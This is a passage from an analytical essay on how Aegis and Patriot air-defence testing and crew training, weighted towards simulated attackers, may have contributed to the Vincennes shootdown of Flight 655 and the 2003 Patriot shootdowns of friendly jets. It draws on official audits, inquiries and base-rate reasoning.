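The board's task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and published a short summary in January 2005. It judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were assigned to defend. The board was confident that eight of these engagements succeeded and thought that the ninth probably did.

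The board named three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The first was that Mode IV performed poorly. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed this known fault, and it suggested setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft as extra protection.

The second was that batteries knew too little about what was happening around them. Patriot batteries, Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft could not routinely share their tracks, because they lacked the communication links and the ability to match tracks from different radars. Commanders tended to assume that they did share them. A battery's closest contact was its battalion headquarters, and even that link was sometimes weak. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that commanders should tell Patriot operators which aircraft were likely to fly over them. That would have given crews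 a local base rate, which they could not work out from a single radar display.

The third was a poor match between the conditions in Iraq and the way Patriot operated. The Defense Science Board accepted that, under heavy missile attack, Patriot would have to run largely automatically and its operators would have to trust the software. But Iraq's missiles were few and relatively slow, and they came amid thousands of friendly flights. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would mean changing the software and displays as well as the training.

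This third finding is the clearest official statement that the Army had prepared Patriot for heavy missile attacks but used it in a sky full of friendly aircraft. However, the board applied the finding to the whole system and did not separate the effect of crew training from that of the software. Its summary also doesn't rank the three shortfalls. Raytheon, which builds Patriot, read the findings as confirmation that the system had performed as designed.

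### Aircraft that the computer showed as missiles

Adding friendly aircraft to the drills would not have been enough to prevent these mistakes. If the Army had matched the frequency in Iraq exactly, with 4,600 friendly aircraft in the simulator for each missile, and the simulated computer had labelled every one of them correctly, the crew would have learned that hostile tracks were rare, but also that a missile symbol always meant a missile.

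In that simulator, a missile symbol never appears for a friendly aircraft, so a crew can treat it as conclusive evidence whatever the base rate. In Iraq the symbol was weaker evidence. Nine of the ten tracks that American units engaged as ballistic missiles were ballistic missiles, but the only track they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

The two labels also had different base rates. Iraq was launching ballistic missiles, so a crew had good reason to take a ballistic missile label seriously. An Iraqi anti-radiation missile would normally have required an Iraqi aircraft within range. If Iraqi aircraft hardly flew, nearly every anti-radiation missile label in Kuwait would be false, even if the computer seldom made that mistake. The crew shot down the Tornado only a few days into the invasion, when it could not yet be sure that the Iraqi air force would stay on the ground,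 and it had little information from outside its own cabin.

Better drills would have included friendly aircraft that the computer mislabelled, along with evidence that they were friendly. The crew tracking the Tornado could have used a Mode I reply, a report from another unit or a change in flight path. The most useful habit might have been to watch the track a little longer, since the label would probably have changed. But if the missile had been real, it could have destroyed the radar and possibly killed the crew while they waited, so they would also have needed to practise judging how long they could safely wait.

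## What did official tests of Aegis and Patriot put in the sky?

Patriot crews trusted the computer when it labelled a target as a missile, and testers were best placed to warn them of its mistakes. If testers had flown enough friendly and civil aircraft past Aegis and Patriot, they could have measured how often each system and its crew mistook these aircraft for attackers. The public accounts of these tests cover mostly drones and missiles, with very little about other traffic.

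### Aegis against drones

The fullest public source on the Aegis tests is *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting*, a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress. It covers the operational tests of six weapons, including the Aegis system for a new destroyer, the DDG-51. GAO published the report on 26 July 1988, 23 days after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, but its auditors had finished their fieldwork in March, so the shootdown can't have influenced what they looked for.

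The first DDG-51 was still under construction when the Navy tested its radar on land at Moorestown, New Jersey, in 1986. The radar could detect and track targets there, but the testers could not fire missiles. Officials relied on tests at sea in 1983, 1984 and 1986 for evidence that the whole system worked. Those tests used Aegis cruisers of the same class as the Vincennes, with drones as targets.

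GAO asked 11 questions about the realism of each weapon's tests. The table gives the main answers for Aegis.

| Question | GAO's finding for Aegis |
|---|---|
| Were the operators typical? | No significant problem |
| Were the support staff typical? | Outside specialists repaired faults before one set of tests and during another |
| Was the crew under realistic stress? | The crew had several kinds of advance warning |
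| Did the physical environment resemble the intended one? | No significant problem |
| Did the targets resemble real threats? | Significant problems, with the details classified |
| Was the equipment the version the Navy would buy? | The land site had one pre-production radar array instead of four |

GAO removed classified passages from the public version, including details of the targets and how hard the tests had stressed the equipment, so the public can't tell how many drones flew at once. The tests at sea covered several types of target, with and without radar jamming, but the Navy ran too few tests of any one scenario to get statistically valid results.

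### What the crews knew in advance

The crews knew a good deal about each attack before it came. For safety, aircraft that dropped chaff (material that confuses radar) did so before the test event and then left the area, so the crew could tell when and where to look. The Navy stopped the crew from using the radar during these preparations only in the 1983 tests. Crews also received intelligence notices. The testers' lists of events, though partly blacked out, gave the time of a test to within six to eight hours and the type of aircraft that would launch the drone. Drones could come only from a predictable direction because of the shape of the test range, and the Navy's testers told GAO that it took no "mental magician" to work it out.

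The auditors objected that these warnings removed the element of surprise. The testers answered that the warnings were irrelevant because Aegis could run without human intervention. That is a reasonable reply about how fast the system reacts, but the warnings also spared the crew from having to identify anything. If a crew knows that a drone will arrive from the north-east this afternoon, a track from the north-east is very likely to be the target, even before anyone has looked at its speed, altitude or transponder replies.

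Some harmless aircraft flew in these tests, namely those that laid the chaff and launched the drones. The crew didn't have to tell them from attackers under pressure, because the schedule largely showed in advance which were which.

### Questions about the enemy

The public part of GAO's Aegis appendix mentions friendly aircraft once, as support for the ship. The Navy's test plan listed as a critical issue whether the destroyer could fight air, submarine and surface threats at the same time, "with and without support from friendly aircraft". The appendix doesn't mention airliners or other civil traffic.

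The deleted passages might discuss other traffic. But GAO published its full list of questions, and none covers whether harmless aircraft were present or how often the crew engaged one. The closest question is about the physical environment, which GAO took to include IFF along with terrain, weather and clutter. Aegis was the only one of the six weapons with no significant problem under that heading. GAO did not describe the IFF conditions, so the Navy may have tested identification to some extent that the public version leaves out.

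The auditors compared the enemy forces in each test with official assessments of the threat, but made no similar comparison for friendly or civil traffic. They were following Pentagon policy, which required "threat-representative hostile forces". Eleanor Chelimsky, who directed the study, presented its findings to a House panel ten weeks after the shootdown and again criticised tests in which the enemy was too weak or too thinly spread. In *Weapons Testing*, Chelimsky (1988) concluded that the results were biased upward, making weapons look more effective than they would be in combat.

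GAO's remedy included denser and more capable enemy forces, which would give a better estimate of how many attackers a system could stop. Adding those forces would raise the hostile share of tracks further unless the testers added harmless aircraft too.

GAO did notice in one case that the mix of targets could inflate a weapon's results. In a test of the Imaging Infrared Maverick, a missile that aircraft fire at tanks and other vehicles, 14 of the 17 vehicles in the target area were armoured, although Air Force intelligence officials said that columns with more trucks than tanks were equally likely. The auditors pointed out that this mix made a pilot more likely to pick an armoured target. A pilot who locked onto a vehicle at random would have been right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent if only five of the 17 had been armoured. The trucks were enemy vehicles too, so a wrong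 choice wasted a missile but was not fratricide. Still, the share of targets in this official test was close to the 80 per cent in the earlier worked example.

### A shortage of realistic enemies

In the years before 1988, auditors complained that the services had too few realistic simulated enemies to test against. GAO's *Better Planning And Management Of Threat Simulators And Aerial Targets Is Crucial* (1983) covers drones that imitate enemy aircraft and missiles, and simulators that imitate enemy radars and jammers. A Pentagon-sponsored study had found that at least 60 of the 84 test programmes planned for 1982 to 1987 might lack simulators they needed. As of 1981, the United States could simulate 61 per cent of the relevant surface-to-air missile radars, 27 per cent of the radars on enemy fighters, and no airborne jammers.

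A shortage of drones limited the tests of both Aegis and Patriot. No drone could properly imitate a supersonic missile skimming the sea, so the Navy was about to deploy its first Aegis cruiser, the Ticonderoga, without showing that it could stop one. The Army wanted a fast, high-flying drone called Firebolt for its Patriot tests. The Air Force had planned to deploy Firebolt in 1981, but the date slipped to 1985, too late for the Patriot tests. One reason was that drones competed for money and attention with weapons such as the F-15 fighter.

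The Pentagon replied that its testing programme was adequate overall, though it accepted that drones and simulators needed work. GAO gave the example of the Sparrow air-to-air missile, which the Air Force had tested against unrealistic targets. When pilots first used it in Vietnam, it missed more often than it hit.

GAO's *Operational Test and Evaluation Can Contribute More to Decisionmaking* (1986) reviewed 16 years of reports on weapons testing. It counted 32 cases of unrealistic tests and 27 in which test resources were limited or missing. It sorted the problems into five categories: poor plans, missing resources, lack of realism, premature production decisions and inadequate reporting. It had no separate category for mistaken attacks on friendly forces.

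So auditors and officials mostly pressed test designers to simulate attacks. Drones were scarce, and using one to imitate an airliner would have left one fewer for those attacks.

### Patriot's tests before the war

The Army ran four operational tests of the new PAC-3 missile between February and May 2002. The Arms Control Association reports that PAC-3 missiles destroyed two of their five assigned targets. Of the seven missiles the Army meant to fire, two destroyed their targets, one hit its target without destroying it, one missed and three did not launch. The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that two of three older PAC-2 missiles hit their targets in the same tests, and that both targets were drone aircraft.

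These accounts report the number of targets destroyed. They mention no friendly aircraft that Patriot was supposed to leave alone, and no score for doing so. The only aircraft they describe are the drones, which Patriot was meant to shoot down. The Los Angeles Times reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. If that is right, Patriot crews saw no enemy aircraft over Iraq, even though these tests had used aircraft only as targets.

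The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, issued its report on the PAC-3 system in October 2002, five months before the invasion. Its public comments after the war were still about hitting missiles. The *Director's Introduction* to its annual report for 2003 named only one shortfall for Patriot, which was that the tests had not demonstrated ripple fire, in which a battery launches interceptors in succession at a ballistic missile. The introduction did not mention the two friendly jets.

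Friendly aircraft did take part in the joint exercises of 2000 and 2002, and Patriot units made simulated attacks on some of them. They made two such mistakes in the first exercise, in March 2000, a military spokesperson told Boese. The second exercise took place in April 2002, in the middle of the four operational tests, when Patriot was also failing to hit targets on the firing range.

### Who knew, and why nobody fixed it

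The exercises showed that Patriot could attack friendly aircraft, but the spokesperson did not explain why it had. The cause could have been an identification failure, in which the crew knows that the track is an aircraft but can't establish that it is friendly. It could also have been a classification failure, in which the computer misclassifies the aircraft as a missile, as it did in both shootdowns of 2003.

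Officials had known about the first fault for years. Coyle, the Pentagon's former testing chief, told Government Executive that joint tests in the early 1990s had revealed communications problems when air defence units tried to tell friend from foe. In a 1995 official report, he traced part of the trouble to the services' different message formats and methods for matching tracks.

There is less public evidence for the second fault, and most of it comes from Hawley, who found that operational tests had revealed the fault but that the crews never learned of it. How often the testers saw the fault is not public.

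Coyle's explanation was that identification "clearly was not a priority" for the people developing the equipment. That may well be true, and one likely reason is that no single programme could have fixed the problem. A Patriot battery recognises a friendly jet using a transponder that another service maintains, codes that a headquarters sends out and tracks from other units' radars. The Patriot programme could, however, improve its own missile without anyone else's cooperation and demonstrate the improvement on a firing range.

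DOT&E wrote that tests linking several systems in a realistic setting were expensive, and that the services were often reluctant to pay for them. Some tests had therefore become secondary to training exercises, where the testers' goals competed with the trainers'. As a result, Patriot encountered friendly aircraft in exercises meant mainly for training, while the operational tests that officials used to judge the weapon were mostly about hitting targets.

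The gap remained after the war. *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, an assessment by Pentagon testers for 2005, lists five flight tests, all against targets representing attacking missiles. The testers asked for more simulators that could load a whole battalion with realistic numbers of tracks, "including friendly aircraft". They also wanted Patriot tested in joint exercises with many types of aircraft.

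### Why attackers fill the scenarios

Test designers had sensible reasons for flying so many attackers. The first is how officials write requirements. The Navy wanted to know whether the DDG-51 could find, track and intercept attackers, so sending it attackers was the natural test. The Navy didn't set a numerical standard even for that. It planned only a "qualitative assessment", because the testers expected to have too few missiles and drones for reliable statistics. They could barely estimate the hit rate with so few drones, and using any of them to represent harmless aircraft would have made the estimate worse.

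Tests with live missiles are also expensive, so a commander who pays for one wants to see an interception. A Patriot missile cost up to $2 million in 2003, and a test also needs a drone, a range and instruments to record the result.

Safety is the biggest limit on what testers can put in the sky. They can't send an airliner full of passengers, or a manned fighter, across a range while a crew decides whether to fire a live missile at it. Unmanned flights were restricted too. Tomahawk cruise missiles on test flights through civil airspace needed two chase aircraft whose pilots could see the missile, so the tests couldn't take place at night or in bad weather. Aegis testers said they couldn't move to the open ocean because they would lose the range's instruments. GAO disagreed, noting that a system for controlling drones far out at sea already existed.

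Cost and safety explain why harmless aircraft were missing from live-fire tests, but they are a weaker excuse for leaving them out of tests without live missiles. Testing whether a crew holds its fire needs no missiles, because the correct result is that nobody launches one. The crew can watch real traffic with the launchers switched off while testers count how often it would have fired. The Aegis radar at Moorestown, a suburb of Philadelphia, could presumably have followed airliners every day, but the public version of the 1988 audit does not mention whether anyone used them to test identification.

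### How a dangerous system can pass

Suppose a system passes its test if it destroys at least 80 per cent of attackers. The testers send it 45 attackers and five friendly aircraft. It destroys 42 of the attackers, or 93 per cent, and attacks none of the friendly aircraft. The system passes, but five friendly aircraft are too few to show whether it is safe for friendly aircraft.

| True false-alarm rate | Chance of no false alarms among five friendly aircraft | Expected false alarms among 1,000 friendly aircraft |
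|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 1 |
| 10% | 59% | 100 |
| 38% | 9% | 380 |

A system that would fire on one friendly aircraft in ten has a better than even chance of a perfect score on the friendly part of the test. The last row uses the false-alarm rate of the crew from the earlier example that kept using its training criterion. Even that crew would have no false alarms in about one test in eleven.

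If the requirement covers only attackers, false alarms don't affect whether the system passes. A system that fired at everything and never missed would destroy all 45 attackers and all five friendly aircraft. It would pass, and 90 per cent of its decisions to fire would be correct. An auditor worried that the test had too few threats might suggest adding another 45 attackers. That would improve the estimate of the hit rate, but the testers would still have only five friendly aircraft from which to estimate the false-alarm rate.

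The Patriot exercise results record two mistakes in March 2000 but do not give the number of friendly flights that Patriot units tracked. If the units had tracked 200, the false-alarm rate would have been 1 per cent. At that rate, the 41,404 coalition sorties of 2003 would have led to about 410 mistaken engagements. If the units had tracked 20,000, the same calculation would give about four.

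## How much of the shootdowns does the training mix explain?

The public record of official tests does not show how often Aegis or Patriot crews would have fired on harmless aircraft, so there is no baseline for judging the crews of 1988 and 2003. Blaming their training means claiming that crews with the same displays and orders would have held fire more often if they had trained on a more realistic mix.

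An experiment could test this by training some crews mostly on attackers and others on realistic traffic, including airliners leaving Bandar Abbas and friendly jets that the computer labels as missiles. Every crew would then face the events of 3 July 1988 or 23 March 2003 on the same consoles. If both groups fired equally often, the claim would be false. The 1988 investigation reconstructed what one crew did but did not compare crews with different training, so the evidence has to come from weighing rival causes and comparing units that behaved differently.

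### False reports on the Vincennes

Captain Will Rogers of the Vincennes had little time and bad information. U.S. Defense Department investigators calculated that he decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. The head of US Central Command thought the real decision had taken less than a minute, as the aircraft came within ten miles. By then Rogers had heard false reports that the aircraft had answered an IFF query as an F-14 and that it was diving.

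A crew with better training could have picked up the same stray IFF reply. Whether Rogers would still have fired depends on what he expected and what else he believed. The table uses Bayes' rule to give the probability that the aircraft was hostile, with invented figures for the strength of the evidence. It assumes that a hostile aircraft is 100 times as likely as a harmless one to give an F-14 reply, ten times as likely to be descending, and one-tenth as likely to be climbing.

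| Hostile share the crew expects among such tracks | Crew believes the aircraft is descending | Crew believes the aircraft is climbing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (hostile-heavy training) | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 10% (ship under fire) | 99% | 53% |
| 1% (ordinary traffic) | 91% | 9% |

Realistic expectations alone would not have been enough to prevent the mistake. A crew that expected 1 per cent of such tracks to be hostile, but believed both false reports, would still have been 91 per cent sure of an attack. Knowing the correct altitude would not have helped a crew that expected 80 per cent to be hostile. Different figures would change these results, but the effects of the causes would still multiply, so nobody can attribute a fixed percentage of the mistake to training.

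In this example, better training helps most if it also gets the crew to check the altitude. The investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer, which showed the aircraft climbing. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended showing the vital data on the large screens and considering a "climbing" or "descending" label. That label could have corrected the false report regardless of how the crew had trained. Display design is therefore a serious rival to the training mix as an explanation, and it is probably easier to fix than sailors' habits in a gun battle.

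Drills full of attackers may also have hidden a weakness in how Rogers organised his crew. The general thought that putting an inexperienced officer in charge of the missiles had removed a check on reports about the aircraft, but that Rogers could not have foreseen the problem from earlier drills. If nearly every approaching aircraft in a drill is hostile, a crew can fail to check reports and still not shoot down anything harmless.

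### Rogers and his critics

Rogers may have created some of the time pressure himself. Evans, a retired Marine officer, writes in *USS Vincennes Case Study* that Rogers headed towards the Iranian boats at top speed for 30 minutes, and that a slower approach would have left more time to sort out the traffic. Rogers told Evans that he wanted to bring his helicopter back under the protection of the ship's missiles. Evans objects that the helicopter could fly three times as fast as the ship and could have left on its own. The naval historian Cox writes that Rogers had repeatedly lobbied for a more active role in the Gulf.

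Commander David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, made similar criticisms in public in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* quotes him saying that the Vincennes was nicknamed "Robo Cruiser" and that restraint was not its "long suit". Evans also quotes a letter from an analyst who had helped with war games on a tactics course that Rogers attended, and who claimed that Rogers habitually broke the rules of engagement in them. The letter is weak evidence, because Evans does not name the analyst and it was written after the shootdown. If it is accurate, Rogers's temperament may have mattered more than his crew's drills.

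Rogers rejects the charge of aggression. In a reply printed with Evans's article, he cites the ship's high readiness ratings, but these do not show what mix of tracks the crew had practised on.

Rogers has a better case on the altitude error, which he blames on track numbers. The Vincennes crew first tracked Flight 655 as 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the Sides crew was using. Minutes later, HMS Manchester transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly jet more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who then asked about 4474 could have received an answer about the wrong aircraft.

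In her master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) compared the crew's memories with the recorded data and found support for this explanation. She concluded that stress had mattered less than the failure to tell the two aircraft apart, whereas the Navy psychiatrist and physiologist who advised the investigators had emphasised stress and fatigue. *The Vicennes incident*, a later study from the same naval college, treats the swapped numbers as one possible explanation.

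The investigators ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft shared the number 4131, but somebody could still have asked about 4474. Their own timeline shows that an operator on the Vincennes briefly selected the jet with that number, which was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered Flight 655 flying at 445 and 450 knots, although its real speed was about 380. The similarity between these speeds and the jet's makes Rogers's explanation more plausible than the official report suggests. But Evans points out that before 4474 reappeared, Rogers had already announced that he would fire, so any mix-up could have affected only his final decision.

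Changing the share of hostile tracks in training would not have prevented two numbers from being confused, but practice in crowded skies might have helped the crew notice the mistake sooner.

### What the crew of USS Sides concluded

The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes, and the two ships' computers exchanged data on the same aircraft. Carlson heard the Vincennes crew call it an F-14 but judged that it was not a threat.

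| | Vincennes | Sides |
|---|---|---|
| In a gun battle | Yes | No |
| Path of the aircraft | Towards the ship | Past the ship |
| Identity the captain had heard | F-14 | F-14 |
| Altitude, as the captain understood it | Descending in the last half-minute | Climbing |
| Captain's time in the Gulf | About five weeks | About five weeks |

Carlson told Evans that the aircraft was slow and climbing, that his crew had detected no radar signals from it, and that no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. The last reason is a base rate. A captain who knows how rarely a type of aircraft attacks ships may hold fire even if he has misidentified the aircraft as that type.

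Cox writes that Carlson recognised the aircraft as an airliner. The official record and Carlson's own account show only that he considered it harmless. But two of his sailors, going by its civil transponder code, took it for a regular service that ships' crews called the "Haj flight". The official timeline puts this about three minutes before the launch, though some of its times are estimates. The sailors remembered telling the ship's tactical action officer, but he did not remember hearing it.

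Those sailors recognised a harmless flight that crews in the Gulf already knew. Better training coverage would provide this kind of knowledge, but they could have acquired it by watching real traffic. Their knowledge also made no difference, because it never reached either captain.

Rogers argues that if Carlson understood the situation so well, he should have said so at the time. Carlson partly accepts this. When he heard Rogers announce he would fire, he began to doubt himself and assumed that the crew of the more advanced ship knew something he didn't. The investigators recorded Carlson's judgment that the aircraft was no threat, although Rogers claims that no testimony at the hearings supported Carlson's later criticisms. Carlson testified after everyone knew the aircraft was an airliner, so hindsight may have influenced his account.

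The comparison shows that a captain could reach a different conclusion from much the same data. It is weaker evidence about training, because there is no sign that the crew of the Sides had trained on a more realistic mix. If both crews had trained mostly against attackers, their drills cannot explain why only one captain fired, though the gun battle, the aircraft's path and the false altitude reports can. Carlson also had an easier decision because he did not believe his own ship was in danger.

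### The Stark and the fighting in April

The crew of the frigate USS Stark made the opposite mistake on 17 May 1987. According to Dotterway, an American radar aircraft had told them about an Iraqi F-1 fighter, but they failed to defend the ship, and 37 men died. If the Stark's crew had also trained mostly against attackers, such training does not reliably make crews quick to fire. Their experience in the Gulf may have outweighed the training. Iraq was at war with Iran, not with the United States, and the 1988 investigators described the attack as "erroneous".

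After the attack on the Stark, commanders received revised rules emphasizing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In the signal detection model, the attack made a miss look worse, which lowers the criterion even if the crew's estimate of the base rate stays the same. A more realistic mix in training would not have removed that pressure.

Recent combat gave the Vincennes crew further reason to expect an attack. On 18 April 1988, the crew of USS Wainwright fired missiles at an Iranian F-4 that had ignored repeated warnings and kept approaching, and damaged it. Flight 655 also approached without answering, from the airfield that Iranian F-4s had used. On 2 July, the crew of USS Halsey warned off an F-14, and intelligence reports predicted an attack over the holiday weekend. These events could have led even a crew that had never drilled to expect an attack.

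This is a strong objection to blaming the exercises for what the crew expected. But training might have prevented the mistake even if it did not create the expectation. News from the Gulf was also hostile-heavy, and a crew could not learn from it how to recognise an innocent aircraft that approached at low altitude and did not answer, but they could have learned this from realistic drills.

They could also have taught the crew to give less weight to unanswered warnings. Evans cites a Navy report to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation body, which found that only one of the warnings to Flight 655 was unmistakably meant for it. The crew of the Sides sent that warning about 40 seconds before the launch.

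The warnings and the fighting probably explain the crew's expectation better than the exercises do. Lack of practice with departing airliners is still a plausible contributing cause, because such practice could have encouraged somebody to check the altitude. There is less reason to think that lowering the share of hostile aircraft in the exercises, without adding departing airliners, would have saved Flight 655.

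### The Tornado

The case for blaming training is stronger for the Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in March 2003, because the British inquiry named the crew's training as a contributory factor.

A working transponder, narrower classification rules or access to the missing Mode I codes might each have saved the Tornado, even if the crew's training had stayed the same. Better drills could only have improved its chances, because the crew had at most about a minute to question the label.

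Training might have made up for some of the missing information. The battery was cut off from the wider air picture, but a crew that had practised on similar traffic would have known that a track without an IFF reply could easily be a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

### An unintended launch

The training mix explains much less about the loss of the F/A-18. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before the system fired. The software stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April it falsely detected a ballistic missile, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar.

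The tactical director, the officer supervising the engagement from battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare, but didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher became available. When the interceptor switched on its seeker, it found no missile and homed on the F/A-18 instead. In Hawley's account, the computer did not misclassify the jet as a missile, and the crew may not have known that they had fired at an aircraft.

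Since the director did not intend to fire, a stricter criterion for firing might not have stopped him. He needed to know what his order would do. Practice with false missile tracks might still have helped by making him doubt the track before he gave the order. The Army's board of inquiry believed he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

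### Trust in the automatic mode

Hawley regards misplaced trust in automation as a major cause of both shootdowns. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told him the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the Army briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard crews could leave the firing to the computer because they would have been facing a nuclear attack. Patriot crews work at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and the computer is more likely to misclassify an object.

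When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode. They needed that mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Hawley argues that the Army's pride in Patriot's performance then turned into complacency and unwarranted trust. He warned about the pitfalls of automation in a 1992 paper, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that he had predicted everything that happened in 2003. The Army had barely begun its 12 years of missile drills when he wrote the paper, so the danger he saw in the automatic mode did not depend on those drills.

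Supervising an automatic system is hard even for well-trained people. They have little to do for long periods, then have to understand an unusual situation and intervene almost immediately. The general who asked for Hawley's study described this as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably, which suggests that even excellent drills would leave some risk.

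Trust also depends partly on the training mix, because a crew learns to trust a simulated computer that is always right. But Hawley mainly criticises the training for being too short and consisting of rote drills. He does not single out the share of hostile tracks, so his findings support blaming the length and style of the training more than the mix.

### The Patriot crews who held fire

Most Patriot units operated among friendly aircraft without shooting any down. The Army had trained its crews in broadly the same way, so training can't explain why these two engagements went wrong and others did not. The false missile tracks, the failed transponder and the unintended order explain that difference better.

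Different training might have prevented the shootdowns, even though training that all the units shared doesn't explain why particular crews fired. Missile drills could have made every crew vulnerable to a false label, though few crews ever had to act on one. Outsiders can't test this because there are no public figures for how often crews held fire on mislabelled aircraft.

Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot crews in the 1991 war came close to firing on friendly aircraft because the automatic mode had misclassified or misidentified them. None of these incidents ended in a shootdown. The crews had trained before the Army turned its attention to missiles, so they may have been better prepared to recognise aircraft. They also used earlier versions of the system and its missiles, and Hawley does not explain what stopped them from firing.

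## What changed in crew training afterwards, and what is the trade-off?

After the shootdowns of 1988 and 2003, researchers for the Navy and the Army largely agreed that crews had learned to carry out routines but needed more practice judging situations that the routines did not fit. Changing the share of hostile tracks was at most a small part of their proposals.

### The Navy after the Vincennes

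Fogarty's team recommended that crews who would operate among airliners also train among them. The Navy then studied how crews make decisions under pressure for more than ten years, including in a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS).

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) summarises two of the Navy's conclusions for an Army audience. Aegis training should develop adaptive decision-making, which means recognising when a drill doesn't fit the situation and working out what to do instead. Ships should also train whole teams as well as individuals. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) adds a third conclusion, that good decisions depend mainly on operators understanding what is happening around them. Better equipment can't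 supply that understanding if operators lack the skill.

All three conclusions fit what went wrong on the Vincennes, where several people had the correct altitude on their displays and nobody corrected the false reports. But they are very general, and neither summary mentions airliners or gives measurements, so the summaries don't show whether crews trained in the new way made fewer mistakes about harmless aircraft.

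The Army researchers also borrowed a method for writing scenarios from a 1998 book on making decisions under stress. Trainers first analyse the job and list the skills it requires. They turn those skills into learning objectives, then write scenario events that force trainees to use the skills. Finally, they measure how the trainees did, diagnose what went wrong and explain it to them.

With this method, a scenario teaches only the tasks somebody listed at the start. If the list includes "intercept a missile" but not "leave a departing airliner alone", the scenario's author has no reason to add the airliner. The hostile-heavy mix could therefore begin in the job analysis, before anyone decides how many tracks to simulate. Hawley and colleagues complain that the Army rarely did this analysis properly and was tempted to update old task lists when a weapon's mission changed.

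### Patriot training after 2003

Hawley's team thought Patriot crews needed much more time to learn. They estimated that a new officer could qualify to run a battery's cabin after about eight months and an enlisted assistant after about nine. More than half of the assistant's initial course dealt with maintenance. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months of training and unit experience to qualify for the officer's post, and an American air traffic controller needed 28 to 40 months. The team did not claim that either was the right length, and the comparison does not show that longer training prevents shootdowns.

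An air traffic controller who moves to a different centre must also repeat on-the-job training, although an experienced one may finish it faster. This matters for base rates because traffic differs from place to place, and the controller learns the local pattern under supervision before handling it alone. A Patriot crew that flew from Texas to Kuwait had to learn the local traffic while already responsible for shooting down missiles.

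The Army's first big chance to train differently came with a software upgrade intended to fix many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. Hawley's team watched one unit prepare to test it between autumn 2005 and summer 2006. The unit completed its training events, but its soldiers and crews did not meet their performance objectives, so a unit could still complete its training schedule without becoming competent. Hawley and Mares don't give the scores or say which objectives the crews missed, so it's unclear from their account whether the crews were too ready to fire.

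Hawley and Mares used one battalion's certification programme as a model for improvement. Its crews progressed through simulated air battles of low, medium and then high intensity, and had to finish within 270 days of joining the unit. The two praised this structure but thought the time too short. The stage descriptions define progress by how intense a battle the crew can fight, and don't specify a level of friendly traffic. This gives instructors more reason to add attackers, although an intense battle can also include many friendly aircraft.

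The Defense Science Board asked for training scenarios with surprises in them. Hawley's team agreed, but warned against just inserting the events of 2003, because crews would learn to recognise those particular faults and handling them would become another routine. The team also found that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same trainees, who recognise it and play to win.

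By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right and had added checks on decisions to fire. Trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned to query the system about a doubtful label. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one. Mistakes like those of 2003 also kept occurring in operational tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley doesn't say how many, and software faults may have contributed, but such mistakes are what one would expect if crews had learned a few specific incidents instead of how to recognise a new one.

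The quickest change in 2003 was to the crews' orders. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire on their own initiative, even in self-defence. Units then needed specific permission for each engagement, which Hawley thinks often takes too long to get when the target is a ballistic missile. In the signal detection model, this is like setting a very strict criterion. Patriot units did not fire again during the invasion and, luckily, there were no more missiles to stop. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

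### Why no single mix is right

Crews need to practise against attackers. The officer in charge of missiles on the Vincennes repeatedly pressed the wrong button during the engagement, and the same mistake in a real attack could have led to the loss of the ship. But a drill with a realistic mix of traffic gives crews very few attackers to practise on.

Suppose, for illustration, that a crew has to deal with 50 attackers before its procedures become reliable, and that a simulator shows it 100 tracks an hour.

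| Hostile share of tracks | Harmless tracks the crew sees | Time needed to see 50 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 | 38 minutes |
| 50% | 50 | 1 hour |
| 10% | 450 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 4,950 | 50 hours |
| 0.02%, the ratio of flights to missiles in Iraq | About 230,000 | 2,300 hours |

At the ratio of hostile to harmless tracks in Iraq, the crew would need almost a year of full-time practice. If 80 per cent of the tracks were hostile, the crew would finish in under an hour, but it would have seen only 13 harmless tracks and learned to expect an attacker four times out of five.

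An even mix is a reasonable compromise for learning to tell attackers from harmless aircraft, because the crew sees plenty of both. In the signal detection model, this practice increases the crew's sensitivity. But the crew still learns to expect the wrong share of hostile aircraft. If the true share is 1 per cent, a crew that expects 50 per cent starts with odds that an aircraft is hostile 99 times too high.

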